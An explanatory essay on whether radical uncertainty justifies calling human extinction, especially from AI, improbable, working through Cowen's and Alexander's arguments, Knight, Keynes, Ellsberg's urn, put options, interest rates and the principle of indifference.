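# Radical uncertainty and the probability of human extinction

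## What is disputed, and what do the terms mean?

Existential risk is the chance of an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Some writers argue that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a new technology, so every specific scenario, including extinction, should be considered unlikely. Others respond that ignorance is no reason to call extinction unlikely, and that people should express their uncertainty as a probability. Most of the recent argument is about artificial intelligence (AI), but it also applies to nuclear war, asteroids and other natural hazards.

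People on both sides often run three claims together:

- (a) Nobody can justify a probability of human extinction.
- (b) Human extinction is improbable.
- (c) We may act as if human extinction were improbable.

Claim (a) is about what anyone can conclude from the evidence. Claim (b) is a rough statement about probability, so a person who asserts both (a) and (b) must explain how "improbable" can be justified when no probability can. Claim (c) is about conduct, and a person can accept either (b) or (c) without the other. Householders insure against fires they think improbable, and someone who thinks a danger quite likely may still ignore it because no precaution would help. The open question is whether (a), if true, supports (b) or (c).

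The economist Tyler Cowen made versions of all three in one blog post on Marginal Revolution, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote of AI's long-run effects, "No one can foresee those futures!", which is close to (a). He recommended a radical agnosticism in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", and he called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, which is close to (b). He concluded that "we should take the plunge", which goes at least as far as (c), though he also had other reasons, including the benefits of cheap intelligence and his view that the long technological calm is ending whatever anyone decides.

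Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to infer "it'll be fine" from "we can't predict anything about it". Alexander put the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 33%. Neither man claims to know how AI will turn out, but they disagree about what someone who doesn't know is entitled to believe. This disagreement is much older than AI.

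### Credence and frequency

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens. The same decimal can express either, which causes a lot of confusion.

Suppose a traveller thinks the capital of Pennsylvania is probably Philadelphia. She could count how many of the fifty American states have their largest city as capital. That count is a frequency, a fact about the states that is the same for everyone. Her credence is how sure she is that the capital is Philadelphia. She might base it partly on the count and partly on a vague memory of a school quiz, and a companion with other memories might reasonably be less sure. Once she looks up the answer and finds that it is Harrisburg, her credence in Philadelphia drops to nearly 0, but the frequency does not change.

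In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), a policy brief that shares its title with a book he wrote with Mervyn King, the British economist John Kay uses the same example to argue against this way of talking. He accepts that one can call it "likely" that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, or be "confident" that it is Harrisburg. But he calls a probability of 0.7 for Philadelphia meaningless, because "it either is the capital or it is not". This is right about frequencies, since Philadelphia is not the capital seven times out of ten. The objection has less force against credences, because someone who reports a credence of 0.7 is describing how sure she is, and she can agree that the fact is already fixed. Kay's larger complaint, that such a number adds false precision to the word "likely", is harder to dismiss.

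Any probability of human extinction has to be a credence, or degree of belief, because humanity has only one history and nobody can count how often it ends. Alexander's 33% is a credence, and so is every other p(doom), the informal name in the AI debate for a person's credence that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Calling these numbers credences does not make them justified.

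### Risk, uncertainty and radical uncertainty

Claim (a) has a long history in economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases in which the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which the distribution is not known, which he thought usually happens because the situation is so nearly unique that "it is impossible to form a group of instances". An insurer can pool ten thousand houses so that fire losses nearly average out, but a merchant judging whether a novel product will sell has no group of similar cases to pool.

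Economists now use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where someone can list the possible outcomes but cannot justify probabilities for them. Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, illustrates it with a gambler who faces ten doors, each hiding a roulette wheel with a different distribution of results. If she were playing a single fair wheel, she could not predict the next spin, but she could predict how often each number would come up in the long run. She does not know which wheel she will play when she is facing the doors.

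Knight wrote that when only a single instance is at stake, it makes no difference for conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person estimates the chances as so many successes in so many trials and feels towards that estimate as he would towards any other probability. This sits awkwardly with the view, often supported by citing Knight, that numbers are useless in unique situations. Knight added that sensible people seldom treat a case as wholly isolated, since gains and losses tend to cancel over a lifetime of decisions, but he made an exception for a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or his life. Extinction seems to belong with that exception. If so, Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty matters rather little to someone deciding what to do about a danger that can strike only once, though it matters a great deal to an insurer.

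Scholars still argue about what Knight meant. Kay cites a 1987 paper by Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell, who claimed that Knight shared the modern view that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities. Kay thinks this claim rewrites history. Knight's passage about single instances gives LeRoy and Singell some support, but there he describes how people feel and behave, and does not say that their estimates are well founded.

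John Maynard Keynes (1937) stated the negative claim more bluntly in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of the previous year. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. For these, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

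Keynes observed that people carry on as if upheavals such as a European war would not happen. He did not himself infer that such a war was improbable, and one began two years later. Because people have to act, they fall back on conventions. The first is to treat the present as a much better guide to the future than experience warrants, and largely to ignore changes about which they know nothing. This is close to (c) in practice. Keynes was explaining how investors keep up the appearance of being rational, and he thought the convention flimsy because new fears or hopes could suddenly overturn it.

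For Knight and Keynes, the difficulty is attaching probabilities to outcomes that one can at least name. Kay and King (2020) go further in *Radical Uncertainty*, replacing the old pair of terms with "resolvable" and "radical" uncertainty. Uncertainty is resolvable if someone can remove it by looking up the answer, or if it fits a known distribution such as that of a roulette wheel. All other uncertainty is radical, and in much of it "we often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen". Radical uncertainty includes vagueness, ignorance and ill-defined problems, and covers the wide range of cases between a long losing streak at roulette, which is rare but calculable, and events that nobody could have imagined.

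A narrower definition of radical uncertainty is more useful for thinking about extinction. In this sense, it is a situation in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition to distinguish it from Knightian uncertainty, in which an analyst can list the events and lacks only their probabilities. The paper argues that nobody has yet thought of some of the harms relevant to advanced AI, and that when the set of outcomes is indeterminate, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning". It sorts possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. Human extinction belongs to the second group. People can easily name it as an outcome, but they cannot list all the ways it might come about. The paper still recommends estimating probabilities.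 It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate a probability and a cost for each.

The 2020 pandemic shows how someone can deny that a specific event had a probability and still expect events of that kind. Kay and King's book, published that March, had warned that "we must expect to be hit by an epidemic" from a virus that did not yet exist. Kay later maintained that it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 had been. His practical advice was to build in spare capacity and keep the parts of a system separate, so that one failure does not bring down the rest. This position accepts something like (a) for the Wuhan outbreak but rejects the counterparts of (b) and (c) for epidemics in general.

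### The opposing view, and Ellsberg's urn

The idea that any uncertainty can be expressed as a credence comes mainly from Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed in 1926 that the degree of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, so someone who believes a claim to degree 1/3 would bet on it at odds of 2 to 1. Savage, an American statistician, proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey a short list of postulates chooses as if she had a numerical probability for every event and were maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by those probabilities.

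The view won over most economists. By the 1960s Milton Friedman, Savage's former collaborator, was dismissing Knight's distinction as invalid, in a passage Kay quotes: "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event." If that is right, Knight's unmeasurable uncertainties can be measured by observing what people choose and inferring what they must believe.

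Daniel Ellsberg, then a young decision theorist, looked for a case in which working back fails. His 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many otherwise reasonable people break Savage's rules and, on reflection, do not want to obey them. The best-known version, given here with payoffs from EconPort, a teaching site for economics, uses an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other sixty are black or yellow, and anywhere from none to all sixty of them may be black. Someone draws one ball at random, and the player chooses first between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

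| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually prefer A to B and D to C. The attraction is that A wins on exactly 30 of the 90 balls and D on exactly 60, whereas B could win on anything from 0 to 60 and C on anything from 30 to 90.

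No belief about the number of black and yellow balls supports both of these choices. If the player thinks there are 20 black balls and 40 yellow, A beats B by 30 winning balls to 20, but C beats D by 70 to 60, so she should have taken C. If she thinks there are 40 black and 20 yellow, D beats C by 60 to 50, but B beats A by 40 to 30, so she should have taken B. If she thinks there are 30 of each, both pairs are tied and she has no reason for a strict preference in either.

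Her credences in red, black and yellow are *r*, *b* and *y*. If she wants the $100 and picks the bet she thinks likelier to win, preferring A to B means that *r* > *b*. Preferring D to C means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and subtracting *y* from both sides leaves *b* > *r*. No credences satisfy both inequalities. Being unsure of the mixture and spreading her belief over all sixty-one possibilities does not remove the contradiction, because the spread still averages out to one value of *b*.

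The postulate that fails here is Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an outcome that pays the same whichever option a player chooses should not affect the choice. A and B both pay nothing on yellow, and C and D both pay $100, so the player should ignore the yellow column. Without it, C is identical to A, and D to B, so a player who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

The evidence in the original paper was informal. Ellsberg reported answers to a related problem with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. He admitted collecting them "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Most people preferred to bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they had to bet on. A small minority preferred the other urn, and some were indifferent. Ellsberg also cited an almost identical experiment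 by the economist John Chipman, which he thought strongly supported the finding.

People do make these choices, but it is less clear what the choices mean. Ellsberg thought that no probabilities could describe such people, and that theories built on probabilities do not apply to them in these cases. He also noted a less flattering possibility, which he attributed to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, that people need more practice in following the axioms. The choices alone cannot settle which reading is right. They show that many people do not hold a single credence in black, but not whether those people could justify one. The players who were indifferent throughout had in effect found one, since treating black and yellow alike gives each a probability of 1/3. Some philosophers instead represent the typical player's state of mind by a set of probabilities, running from 0 to 2/3 for black.

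A player who avoids both bet B, which is on black, and bet C, which is against it, is avoiding the unknown mixture rather than showing that she thinks black is unlikely. She also has advantages that nobody has with extinction. She knows that the three colours are the only possible outcomes and that a third of the balls are red, and afterwards someone can tip out the urn and count.

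## How does the argument from radical uncertainty go?

Cowen wrote his post of March 2023 as an essay and did not number his premises. In order, they are roughly these:

1. Nobody living at the start of printing, or of fossil fuels, had much idea of the changes those technologies would bring.
2. AI is a change of the same order, so nobody can foresee its medium-term or long-term effects.
3. The right response is radical agnosticism, on which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. Extinction caused by AI is one of those scenarios.
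4. Destruction is easier to describe than continued order, so people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism.
5. The calm of recent decades is ending whatever anyone decides, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are.
6. AI offers large benefits, and a country that holds back may get the upheaval without them.
7. So society should go ahead.

The first three steps move from (a), "nobody can foresee this", to (b), "extinction is unlikely". The point about pessimism explains away disagreement. The rest is about how to act and doesn't make extinction less probable. Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he had radical uncertainty about its landing, and he answers that the old stasis is ending anyway. Having to take some risk may change what one should do, but it doesn't make any of the risks smaller.

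In the same post on Marginal Revolution, he supports constructive work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and does not ask anyone to ignore the danger. He mentions that he has funded some of this work through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

### From ignorance to "pretty unlikely"

The historical premise holds for the details of what a technology will bring, but it is doubtful for the broad outlines. Nobody in Gutenberg's time could have predicted the writings of Lenin, one of Cowen's examples of what the press eventually brought. But an alert bishop could have predicted that books would become cheap and that some of them would be heretical. If "AI will kill everyone" is a story about a particular system in a particular laboratory, it is like predicting Lenin. If it is a claim that people will lose control of machines more capable than themselves,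 it is more like the bishop's forecast, except that the bishop had experience of heretics to draw on and we have no comparable experience of such machines.

Cowen also concedes that people can forecast the short-term effects of a technology, if imperfectly. An engineer can say that a reactor design may melt down without having a view on how nuclear power will change civilisation over a century. If the danger from AI lies in how the systems of the next few years will behave, then assessing it is partly a matter of short-term forecasting, and we can't settle the question by pointing to our ignorance about the next century.

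The phrase "pretty unlikely" is also odd coming from an agnostic, because it is a judgement of probability, if a vague one. A religious agnostic declines to say how likely it is that God exists. In that sense of the word, someone who is agnostic about AI should decline to call extinction unlikely or survival likely.

Cowen may instead mean that he spreads his belief over so many futures that each gets only a little. This is coherent, but then he does hold probabilities, and the probability he gives extinction depends on how he divides up the futures.

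Even a strict agnostic can call a story with many steps unlikely, because this takes only arithmetic. The story cannot be more probable than its least probable step, and it is usually much less probable. Cowen makes fun of a "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". If each of nine parts had a 90% chance of being right, given the parts before it, the chance that all nine were right would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%. At 70% each, it would be about 4%. So he can fairly distrust a long argument for doom. But 4% is only the chance that all nine parts of this argument are right. Extinction could still happen some other way, and the same discount applies to a nine-part argument that AI will turn out well.

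Cowen doesn't keep to his agnosticism either. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he thinks AI might prolong American hegemony. Both are forecasts about the longer-run effects of a radical technology, and he says no one is good at making such forecasts. He could answer that the first is only a general lesson from history, since people ended up better off with fire and with printing. That answer is reasonable, but if general lessons count as evidence, his opponents can cite their own.

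### Why doom is easier to describe

The post's most original claim is that people who try to imagine the future from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they think. A working society depends on millions of people adjusting to one another, and nobody can describe in advance how they will do so after a large shock. Any account of a good outcome will therefore have many gaps, and people notice more of them as they keep thinking. The bad outcome seems to have no gaps because a catastrophe takes so little explaining ("boom!", as Cowen puts it).

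Cowen's remedy is to listen to one's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)". The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that order in a market arises from scattered knowledge that no planner has. If so, it is normal not to see how things will fit together, and this is no sign that they won't. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on knowledge people don't yet have.

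The mechanism is plausible, but Cowen gives no evidence for it beyond his impression of people who argued themselves into worry. Some of them may have argued for so long because they were already worried.

Suppose he is right about the bias. How much should it change anyone's credence? Take a person who starts at 10% for extinction by AI and then spends a year on the arguments. Suppose that such a year would persuade 95 people in 100 if the danger were real, and 80 in 100 if it were not. She comes out persuaded. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence on new evidence, puts her new credence at

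(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 11.7%.

Her year of argument should raise her credence by less than two percentage points. If it would have persuaded everyone whether or not the danger was real, she should stay at 10%. The bias can cancel the case for a high credence, but it gives her no reason to go below the 10% she started with, so a low credence would still need its own support.

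There may be a bias in the other direction too. Cowen himself says that most people are psychologically unable to imagine living through rapid historical change, and he regards both optimists' and pessimists' reactions as ways of coping. People who cannot imagine upheaval will probably underestimate the chance of all forms of it, including extinction.

Besides, destruction is easier in the world as well as in stories. There are far more ways for a house to fall down than to stand up. Most houses stand because people keep repairing them, so whether future houses stand depends on whether anyone will still be able to repair them.

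### The replies

Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, and he tried three readings. The first is that things hardly ever wipe out humanity, so one should stay with that low base rate unless there is strong evidence against it. Alexander objects that nobody has a base rate for something that has never happened before. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. He rejects this because the outcomes are neither equally specific nor equally likely. The third is that a danger nobody has proved counts as zero. He thinks doctors followed this rule with the new coronavirus when they took the lack of studies on human transmission as reassurance.

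The second reading fits Cowen's words best, since he calls AI risk distant "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

Alexander also asks what "distant possibility" means. It could mean 33%, 5 to 10%, or 1%, and most people would want very different precautions at 33% than at 1%. He adds that someone totally uncertain about a claim should give it 50%, so anyone with a lower figure must be relying on something besides uncertainty. The 50% rule can't apply to each of three or more mutually exclusive possibilities, because their probabilities would add up to more than 100%. But his point that a lower figure needs some other basis doesn't depend on the rule, because being uncertain about a claim is not in itself a reason to lower one's credence in it.

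Alexander paraphrases Cowen as saying "It'll be fine", though Cowen expects a lot of disruption, some of it bad. But Cowen does go from "unpredictable" to "unlikely", and that is the step Alexander attacks. Alexander's own estimate of 33% is also open to question. He says he has thought about the matter a lot but doesn't show how he got the number, and Cowen would attribute such a number to too much arguing.

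Other critics deny that extinction is a specific scenario. They argue from history that when more capable beings compete with less capable ones, the more capable end up in control, whatever the details. On this view, the good outcomes are the ones that need a special explanation. Some of these critics also argue that real agnosticism would favour doom, because most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, contain nothing that humans value.

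This reverses Cowen's argument but has the same weakness. Engineers do not pick an AI system at random from all possible minds. They train it, largely on human writing, and select for behaviour that people find useful. We don't know how much this helps, and we can't find out by counting possible minds. Agnosticism also counts against confident pessimism, because someone who cannot predict the effects of AI is no more justified in giving extinction a probability of 99% than one of 0.1%.

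A more sympathetic line of thought starts from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that people learn what causes what only from experience. Nobody has experience of a machine that surpasses humans at everything. In his essay *Of Commerce*, Hume also warned against linking too long a chain of consequences, because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. An empiricist of this kind would advise both sides to widen their margins of error and to rely more on experiments with existing AI systems and less on armchair reasoning.

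This is good advice, and it supports Cowen's impatience with long arguments, but it does not justify his estimate of "pretty unlikely". On Hume's view, someone who finds an unfamiliar berry cannot work out by reasoning whether it is poisonous or safe. She would therefore be sensible not to eat many of them.

### "Are you short the market?"

Cowen has another argument, about what the pessimists really believe. It rests on much the same idea as Ramsey's account of belief, that a person's credence in a claim shows in what she is prepared to stake on it.

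*But are you short the market?* (Marginal Revolution, 2022) puts its title question to Americans who predicted that their country would fall apart. Being short means holding a position that gains when prices fall. The post says that seriously pessimistic people take the trouble to arrange their finances accordingly, like the Argentines who set up dollar accounts abroad.

By 2024, in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory*, he was criticizing people who fear AI, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and probability to work out how to do the most good. He listed ten answers he had heard from them and called them all "first-order wrong". One was "But I don't know when the world is going to end!" and another was that money is no use if the world is ending soon. He left readers to work out why each was wrong.

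The latest version of his argument, *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), is more practical. He suggests that worried people spend 5,000 or 10,000 a year on put options. They can keep their other investments, and if nothing happens, they can think of the money as spent on a mistaken insurance policy.

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike, up to a certain date. Suppose a fund that tracks the stock market trades at $100 a share, and a one-year put on it with a strike of $70 costs $0.50. The put is cheap because nobody would currently use it to sell a share for $70 when the market price is $100. Traders call such a put "out of the money". A worried investor buys 10,000 of these puts for $5,000.

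| What happens within the year | Share price | What the puts return | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | $150 | $0 | None |
| Ordinary slump | $75 | $0 | None |
| Visible AI crisis, markets still open | $40 | $300,000 (10,000 × $30) | Real, at least for a while |
| Sudden extinction | No market | $0 | None |

Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who had said his median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. Chivers also saw a smaller chance that AI would kill everyone, which would make shorting pointless. A September 2026 article in Hindustan Times, *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, makes the related point that the seller of protection against that outcome would not be around to pay.

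Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reports that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI is mostly bullish. They told him to buy Nvidia shares, and some recommend options that pay if the whole market rises sharply. They believe AI will become enormously powerful and that this brings a real chance of extinction, but the first belief matters more for an investor. Yglesias admits he finds it a little embarrassing that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

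Simple arithmetic supports his point. Suppose that AI doubles the value of a $100 share if things go well and makes it worthless if everybody dies. With a 10% chance of extinction, the share has an expected value of $180. With a 40% chance, it is still worth $120 in expectation, so a sharply rising stock market is compatible with a very high credence in extinction.

Cowen replies that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, pass through stages of great worry and catastrophe in which the owner of the puts can cash in. As he noted in 2024, prices have to fall only when people recognise that doom might be coming. This answers the simplest objection. A boom beforehand need not ruin the plan either, because an investor who buys puts every year gets a new strike price each time. If the share climbs to $300, her next put might have a strike of $210.

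Suppose the investor sees a 1% chance each year of a fall to $40 for reasons unrelated to AI. That alone makes her puts worth $3,000 on average, which is 1% of $300,000. She paid $5,000, because people who sell insurance charge more than it pays out on average. For the puts to be worth the extra $2,000, AI has to add about two-thirds of a percentage point to the yearly chance of such a fall.

Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance, spread evenly over twenty years, estimates the risk at half a percentage point a year. For her, the puts are a bad buy even if every path to extinction runs through a market crash. Someone with Alexander's 33% estimates about 1.65 points a year and should buy the puts if at least 40% of the paths run through a crash. Both calculations leave out AI disasters that crash the market without ending humanity. A worried person should expect some of those too, which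 strengthens Cowen's case. But the calculations also assume that a dollar in the crisis is worth as much as a dollar today, which overstates the value of the payout to someone with three months to live.

Cowen's question is a fair one for people with a high p(doom) who expect plenty of warning. It has much less force against people who expect extinction to come suddenly, or who put it at 10% over several decades. An essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon also lists practical obstacles. A bet needs a market and a clear way to settle who won, and a short seller can lose money before being proved right. Investors can already trade on milder fears about AI. According to the Hindustan Times article, concern about AI-assisted hacking helped the share price of CrowdStrike, a cyber-security firm, more than double in six months.

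Cowen suspects that people who worry about AI don't buy put options because they sense, deep down, that "it really won't be that bad after all". He may be right about some of them, but their sincerity doesn't affect how dangerous AI is.

### What interest rates can reveal

In a direct bet on extinction, the optimist has to pay the pessimist now, and the pessimist repays him with interest if humanity still exists on an agreed date. This amounts to a loan. If safe lending earns 4% a year, $100 grows to $219 in twenty years. A pessimist whose credence in extinction by then is 33% thinks she has a 67% chance of having to repay, so she should be willing to promise up to $219 / 0.67, or $327, which is like borrowing at 6.1% a year. But the optimist has to lend to someone who sees less reason than most people to save for the repayment.

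In a January 2023 essay, three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. They asked what would happen if investors expected transformative AI soon, meaning AI that could speed up economic growth dramatically. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later, or dead. Lenders would then become scarce, and real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would have to rise. Yet real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. The economists concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, featured the essay that same month in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), two months before he recommended radical agnosticism.

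The academic version, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, uses standard asset pricing theory. A simple textbook formula shows how the argument works:

r ≈ ρ + θg + m

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and *m* is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ = 1%, θ = 1, *g* = 2% and no danger of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people think there is a 33% chance of extinction within twenty years, *m* is about 2% and the rate rises to 5%. But the rate also rises to 5% if growth goes from 2% to 4% and nobody fears extinction.

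High interest rates would therefore not show whether investors expected doom or riches, and they may have other causes too. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over workers' jobs and the income from that work goes to households in proportion to the wealth they held when AI arrived. In the model, the prospect of competing for this income raises interest rates substantially before AI arrives.

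Low interest rates are more informative, because they suggest that investors expect neither a boom nor a catastrophe soon. But only a large danger would raise rates noticeably. A 10% chance of extinction spread over fifty years adds about 0.2 percentage points, and nobody could distinguish that from the other influences on long-term rates.

The formula may also be too simple. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. If AI brings mainly new goods, such as cures for diseases, people might save up to buy them, which would push rates down. And someone who fears extinction might put money into preventing it instead of spending it on holidays. Still, the argument seems to have persuaded at least one prominent worrier. Shapira called one segment of the autumn 2026 podcast episode *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe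 Shift, With Robert Wright* "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".

Prices usually reflect what people know because a trader who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. This incentive is mostly absent for extinction. A contract that pays only once everyone is dead is worthless to its owner, so nobody profits from working out its proper price. A trader who thinks everyone else underestimates the danger can still borrow and spend, but no lender will lend her enough to move a country's interest rate.

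Cowen calls market prices a "testing referendum" on predictions of doom and says they give those predictions basically "zero support". This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 post. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, traders can't either, and their calm is weak evidence against doom. He could reply that traders need to notice only the first signs of trouble, since he accepts that people can forecast the short run. But then prices are evidence only about the next few years and about catastrophes that give warning.

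Insurers also have money at stake, and they have responded to AI risks they can't estimate by trying to avoid covering them, rather than assuming that losses are unlikely. According to the Hindustan Times article, they struggle to price these risks because the threats are new and the evidence is thin. This is close to what Knight meant by uncertainty. In 2026 Insurance Services Office, which sets standards for the industry, released a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims, and several big insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude such threats. Insurers can refuse to take on these risks, but Cowen thinks society no longer has that choice.

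## If every specific scenario is unlikely, is extinction unlikely?

If someone tosses a fair coin twenty times, each exact sequence of heads and tails has a chance of one in 1,048,576. But the chance of at least eight heads is about 87%, because 910,596 of the possible sequences contain eight or more.

The general rule is that the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the scenarios that contain it. For the rule to work, the scenarios have to form a partition, which means that they exclude one another and together cover everything that could happen. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₖ are the probabilities of the scenarios in which humanity dies out, then

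P(extinction) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ

Cowen's premise that every specific future is a distant possibility limits the probability of each scenario, but not the total probability of the scenarios that end in extinction. Someone who divides the future into 200 scenarios and gives each 0.5% will think every one unlikely. Her credence in extinction will be 1% if two of them end in extinction, and 33%, which is Alexander's figure, if 66 do.

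Every specific future in which people survive is also very unlikely, so the same reasoning would imply that humanity will probably go extinct.

The probability of extinction is the combined probability of all the scenarios that end in it, however few they are. A defender of Cowen might answer that far more scenarios end in survival. This may well be true, because humanity could survive in many different ways, but it doesn't make extinction unlikely. A man who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers has a 1 in 6 chance of dying. He could spend the next day in a thousand different ways if he lives and in only one if he dies, but treating all these outcomes as equally likely would wrongly put his chance of dying at 1 in 1,001.

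### The alien starship

Alexander makes this point with a story in his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten. Astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth, and nobody has any idea what it will do. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium for their reactor, convert us to their religion, or settle on Venus and ignore us. They might be long dead, or they might kill everyone. Someone who lists a hundred such possibilities and treats them as equally likely would put the chance that the ship kills everyone at 1%. Listing more than two hundred would bring it below 0.5%.

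A method for estimating a starship's danger is clearly flawed if people can lower the estimate by inventing more harmless scenarios, or raise it by inventing more ways to die.

| How someone divides the possibilities | Number of cases | Cases in which everyone dies | Chance of extinction if all cases are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aliens kill everyone, or they don't | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| The six harmless stories above, or the aliens kill everyone | 7 | 1 | 14% |
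| The same six, or death by plague, bombardment, engine exhaust or loss of sunlight | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Ninety-nine harmless stories, or the aliens kill everyone | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Every row is based on the same information about the aliens. The scenarios aren't equally specific. Alexander gives the example of aliens whose religion obliges them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years. That counts as one scenario on the list, and so does "the aliens want to study us", which covers far more possibilities.

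### Equal chances for which cases?

Every row of the table uses the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to cases when the evidence does not favor any of them. The principle works well for a die because the six faces are physically alike, so there is an obvious way to divide up the possibilities and a good reason to treat them equally. It becomes problematic when there are several natural ways to divide the possibilities.

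The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a well-known example in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and that is all anyone knows about it. How likely is it that the next cube will have a side of half a foot or less? If all lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with a half-foot side has faces of a quarter of a square foot, so if all areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4. Its volume is an eighth of a cubic foot, so if all volumes are equally likely, the answer is 1/8. The question is the same each time, and nothing known about the factory favors one of these assumptions over the others.

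The same thing happens with extinction. Someone might be sure that the yearly chance of extinction is constant and lies between 0.01% and 1%, but have no idea where in that range. If she treats all yearly chances in the range as equally likely, her credence in extinction within a century is about 37%. She could instead describe the range by the average wait until extinction, which runs from 100 years at a 1% yearly chance to 10,000 years at 0.01%. If she treats all those average waits as equally likely, her credence in extinction within a century is about 4%. Both calculations use the same range and no further information.

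This rules out getting "one in a hundred" from ignorance alone. It also rules out Alexander's own claim that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. His example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?", where he treats "greeblic" and "not greeblic" as equally likely. If someone then explains that everything is either greeblic, frobbic or plondic, there seem to be three equally likely cases and the probability falls to a third, though nobody has learned anything about bloxors. Likewise, "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't kill everyone" are two cases, but the second includes everything from utopia to a long decline. Alexander objected to treating unequally specific scenarios as equally likely when discussing starships, and his objection applies here too.

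Alexander doesn't use the 50% rule for AI, since his estimate is 33%. We also know more about human extinction than about bloxors. We know what the words mean and something about how people die and cope with disasters, and any sensible credence has to start from that knowledge.

Benny Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who host the podcast *Increments*, have a different objection to the 50% rule. In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, they call it insane for 50% to mean both "equally likely" and that the speaker has no idea, and they think this makes it harder for people to communicate. Alexander had defended the double meaning by comparing it with the word "no". Dozens of excellent studies support answering "no" when someone asks whether vaccines cause autism. He would also answer "no" if asked whether drinking monkey blood causes autism, but only because nobody has ever suggested it and it would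 be weird if it were true. He thinks the same short answer is fine in both cases, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

He is right about a single bet, because the two kinds of 50% justify the same stake. But they should respond differently to new evidence. If I know that a coin is fair and it lands heads ten times in a row, I should still give heads a 50% chance on the next toss. If I started out thinking that every possible bias was equally likely, the same ten heads should raise my estimate to 11/12, or about 92%. A probability alone doesn't show how easily evidence should change it, which is one of the more useful things to know about an estimate of extinction risk. Chugg and Masrani are right that people usually lose this information when they pass such numbers around. This is a reason to report more than the number, but it doesn't show that the number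 is meaningless.

### How lists influence people's estimates

People seldom apply the principle of indifference on purpose, but experiments suggest that they lean towards it anyway, and that their answers are affected by how someone else has divided up the question.

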